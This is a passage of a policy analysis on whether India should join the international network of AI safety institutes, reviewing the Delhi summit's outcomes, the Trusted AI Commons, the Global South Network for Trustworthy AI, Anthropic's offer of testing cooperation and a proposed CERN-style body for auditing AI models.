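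So far the network's work has barely begun to shape regulation. Its first guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), imposes no obligations and offers advice to evaluators in any country. It covers automated tests of models using existing benchmarks, but not agents, attempts to break safeguards, or studies of whether a model makes a person better at causing harm. It contains little, if anything, that an Indian company would have wanted its government to oppose. Its one link to regulation is a footnote about the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires valid and reproducible tests. The EU wrote that requirement itself, so an Indian seat in the network would not have changed it. The risk of staying outside will grow if the members agree on safety thresholds, or if their planned work on agents becomes the basis for rules on products that Indian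 firms sell.

A second reply is that the network has become less worth joining since the American and British institutes turned towards national security. In February 2026 NIST (2026), the American standards agency, wrote that its AI centre would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions, including those in New Delhi. This is unsurprising for a government body, but it weakens any hope that the network will put developing countries' concerns first. On the other hand, the Mythos case showed that India needs help with hacking in particular, though it is doubtful that membership would bring that help. Adan and colleagues suggest that institutes might best share methods for national security tests only with those that already exchange intelligence, so India could join and still receive only the less sensitive work.

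India might also get much of what it wants without joining the network. Adan and colleagues think institutes can exchange a good deal through informal contacts and bilateral agreements. They also proposed an associate tier for countries whose safety work is just starting. Associates would have a place in working groups but no vote. That would suit India well, but there is no sign that the network has created such a tier. The official announcement of the San Francisco meeting called the ten members "initial", and by July 2026 no new members had joined.

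The network has not avoided India. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* announced that the members would meet at the Delhi summit. The post also lists testing across languages and cultures among the points on which members already agreed. India has pressed for such testing, so on this subject, at least, it has lost little by being outside the network.

### What came out of the Delhi summit

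In *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), Balaraman Ravindran, an IIT Madras professor who chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, rejected the charge that India had dropped safety from the summit series. He said more than 60 percent of the events dealt with safety and related matters. He thought opening with a tiny risk of human extinction would have been the wrong way to start a conversation in countries where AI could improve basic health care and schooling. His group also produced a guidance note, endorsed by 22 countries, on the issues a national AI policy should cover.

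He is right that safety did not disappear, but the 60 percent figure is generous because it includes sessions on cross-border collaboration and on access, which critics say replaced safety. His defence is also stronger on harm from everyday use than on the dangers of frontier models. He acknowledged in the same interview that people had not expected models to find and exploit software flaws on their own, as they did within months of the summit.

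The main practical product of Ravindran's group is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared store of testing tools. He said Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia supported the idea, and the OECD agreed to make the material more visible through its repositories. But governments did not commit enough money for the Commons to develop tools itself. In June 2026, four months after the summit, the organisers had begun to gather material but had not yet launched the Commons. The tests would help an Indian hospital choose a chatbot, but they would not give India access to unreleased models.

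The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI is further along, in that it exists. Five organisations founded it, including Digital Futures Lab in India, Ravindran's centre at IIT Madras and ITS Rio in Brazil, and they launched it at the summit. They announced five projects for the following year:

- benchmarks for AI in many languages
- a classification of gender-related harms
- guidance for governments that buy AI
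- better evaluation methods, starting with effects on jobs
- tests of AI tools for doctors and other health workers

Such groups can find problems that a distant laboratory would miss. At the launch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example of a pregnant woman in Malawi who reports that her waters have broken. Translated literally into English, her words mean that she has thrown away water, so a health chatbot could miss an emergency. Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission promised to support the network, but Ravindran describes the network as unofficial and not backed by any government. It therefore cannot represent India among the institutes. Thigo warned that researchers in developing countries lack the compute and trained testers for this work.

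Anthropic's offer relates more directly to frontier models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the summit that the company hoped to work with India on testing models for safety and security, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic seeks deeper AI cooperation with India*. No testing agreement has been made public. Two months after the summit, the company left India out of the early release of Mythos. Ravindran expects access to become a matter between governments, and suggests that India use its large market to bargain. Bhandari is less confident that the market gives India leverage.

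India has also kept joining other arrangements. In November 2026 it joined a US-led declaration on protecting the technology, infrastructure and supply chains behind AI, as IANS's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026) reported. According to IANS's *India partners as pilot country with ITU to bridge AI gap* (2026), it is one of ten pilot countries for a UN telecommunications agency project that plans a "sandbox" for checking AI tools before wide use. India declined to join China's new World AI Cooperation Organisation, which has 29 participating countries. The Week's opinion piece *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) warned that this could leave India isolated. That seems exaggerated, since India had joined Pax Silica and just hosted the largest AI summit yet. But neither the US-led declaration nor the UN project gives India a way to examine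 frontier models before release.

In his essay in the collection by Singh and colleagues, Bharadwaj suggests that Switzerland use the 2027 summit to open talks on an institution like CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund together. It would independently audit AI models, both scientifically and for the settings where people use them. He reasons that testing is so expensive that usually only large companies and state-backed institutes can do it, which leaves out developing countries and start-ups. He sees little interest among the leading AI countries in a global watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency, so a scientific service is the more realistic request.

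The CERN-style audit body is still only an idea. Its biggest difficulty is that, unlike CERN, which owns its machines, it would depend on companies, most of them American, to open their models to it. The US government might tolerate a laboratory with no power to regulate, but its June 2026 order cutting foreign nationals off from Anthropic's Fable 5 would have shut most of the laboratory's staff out of that model.
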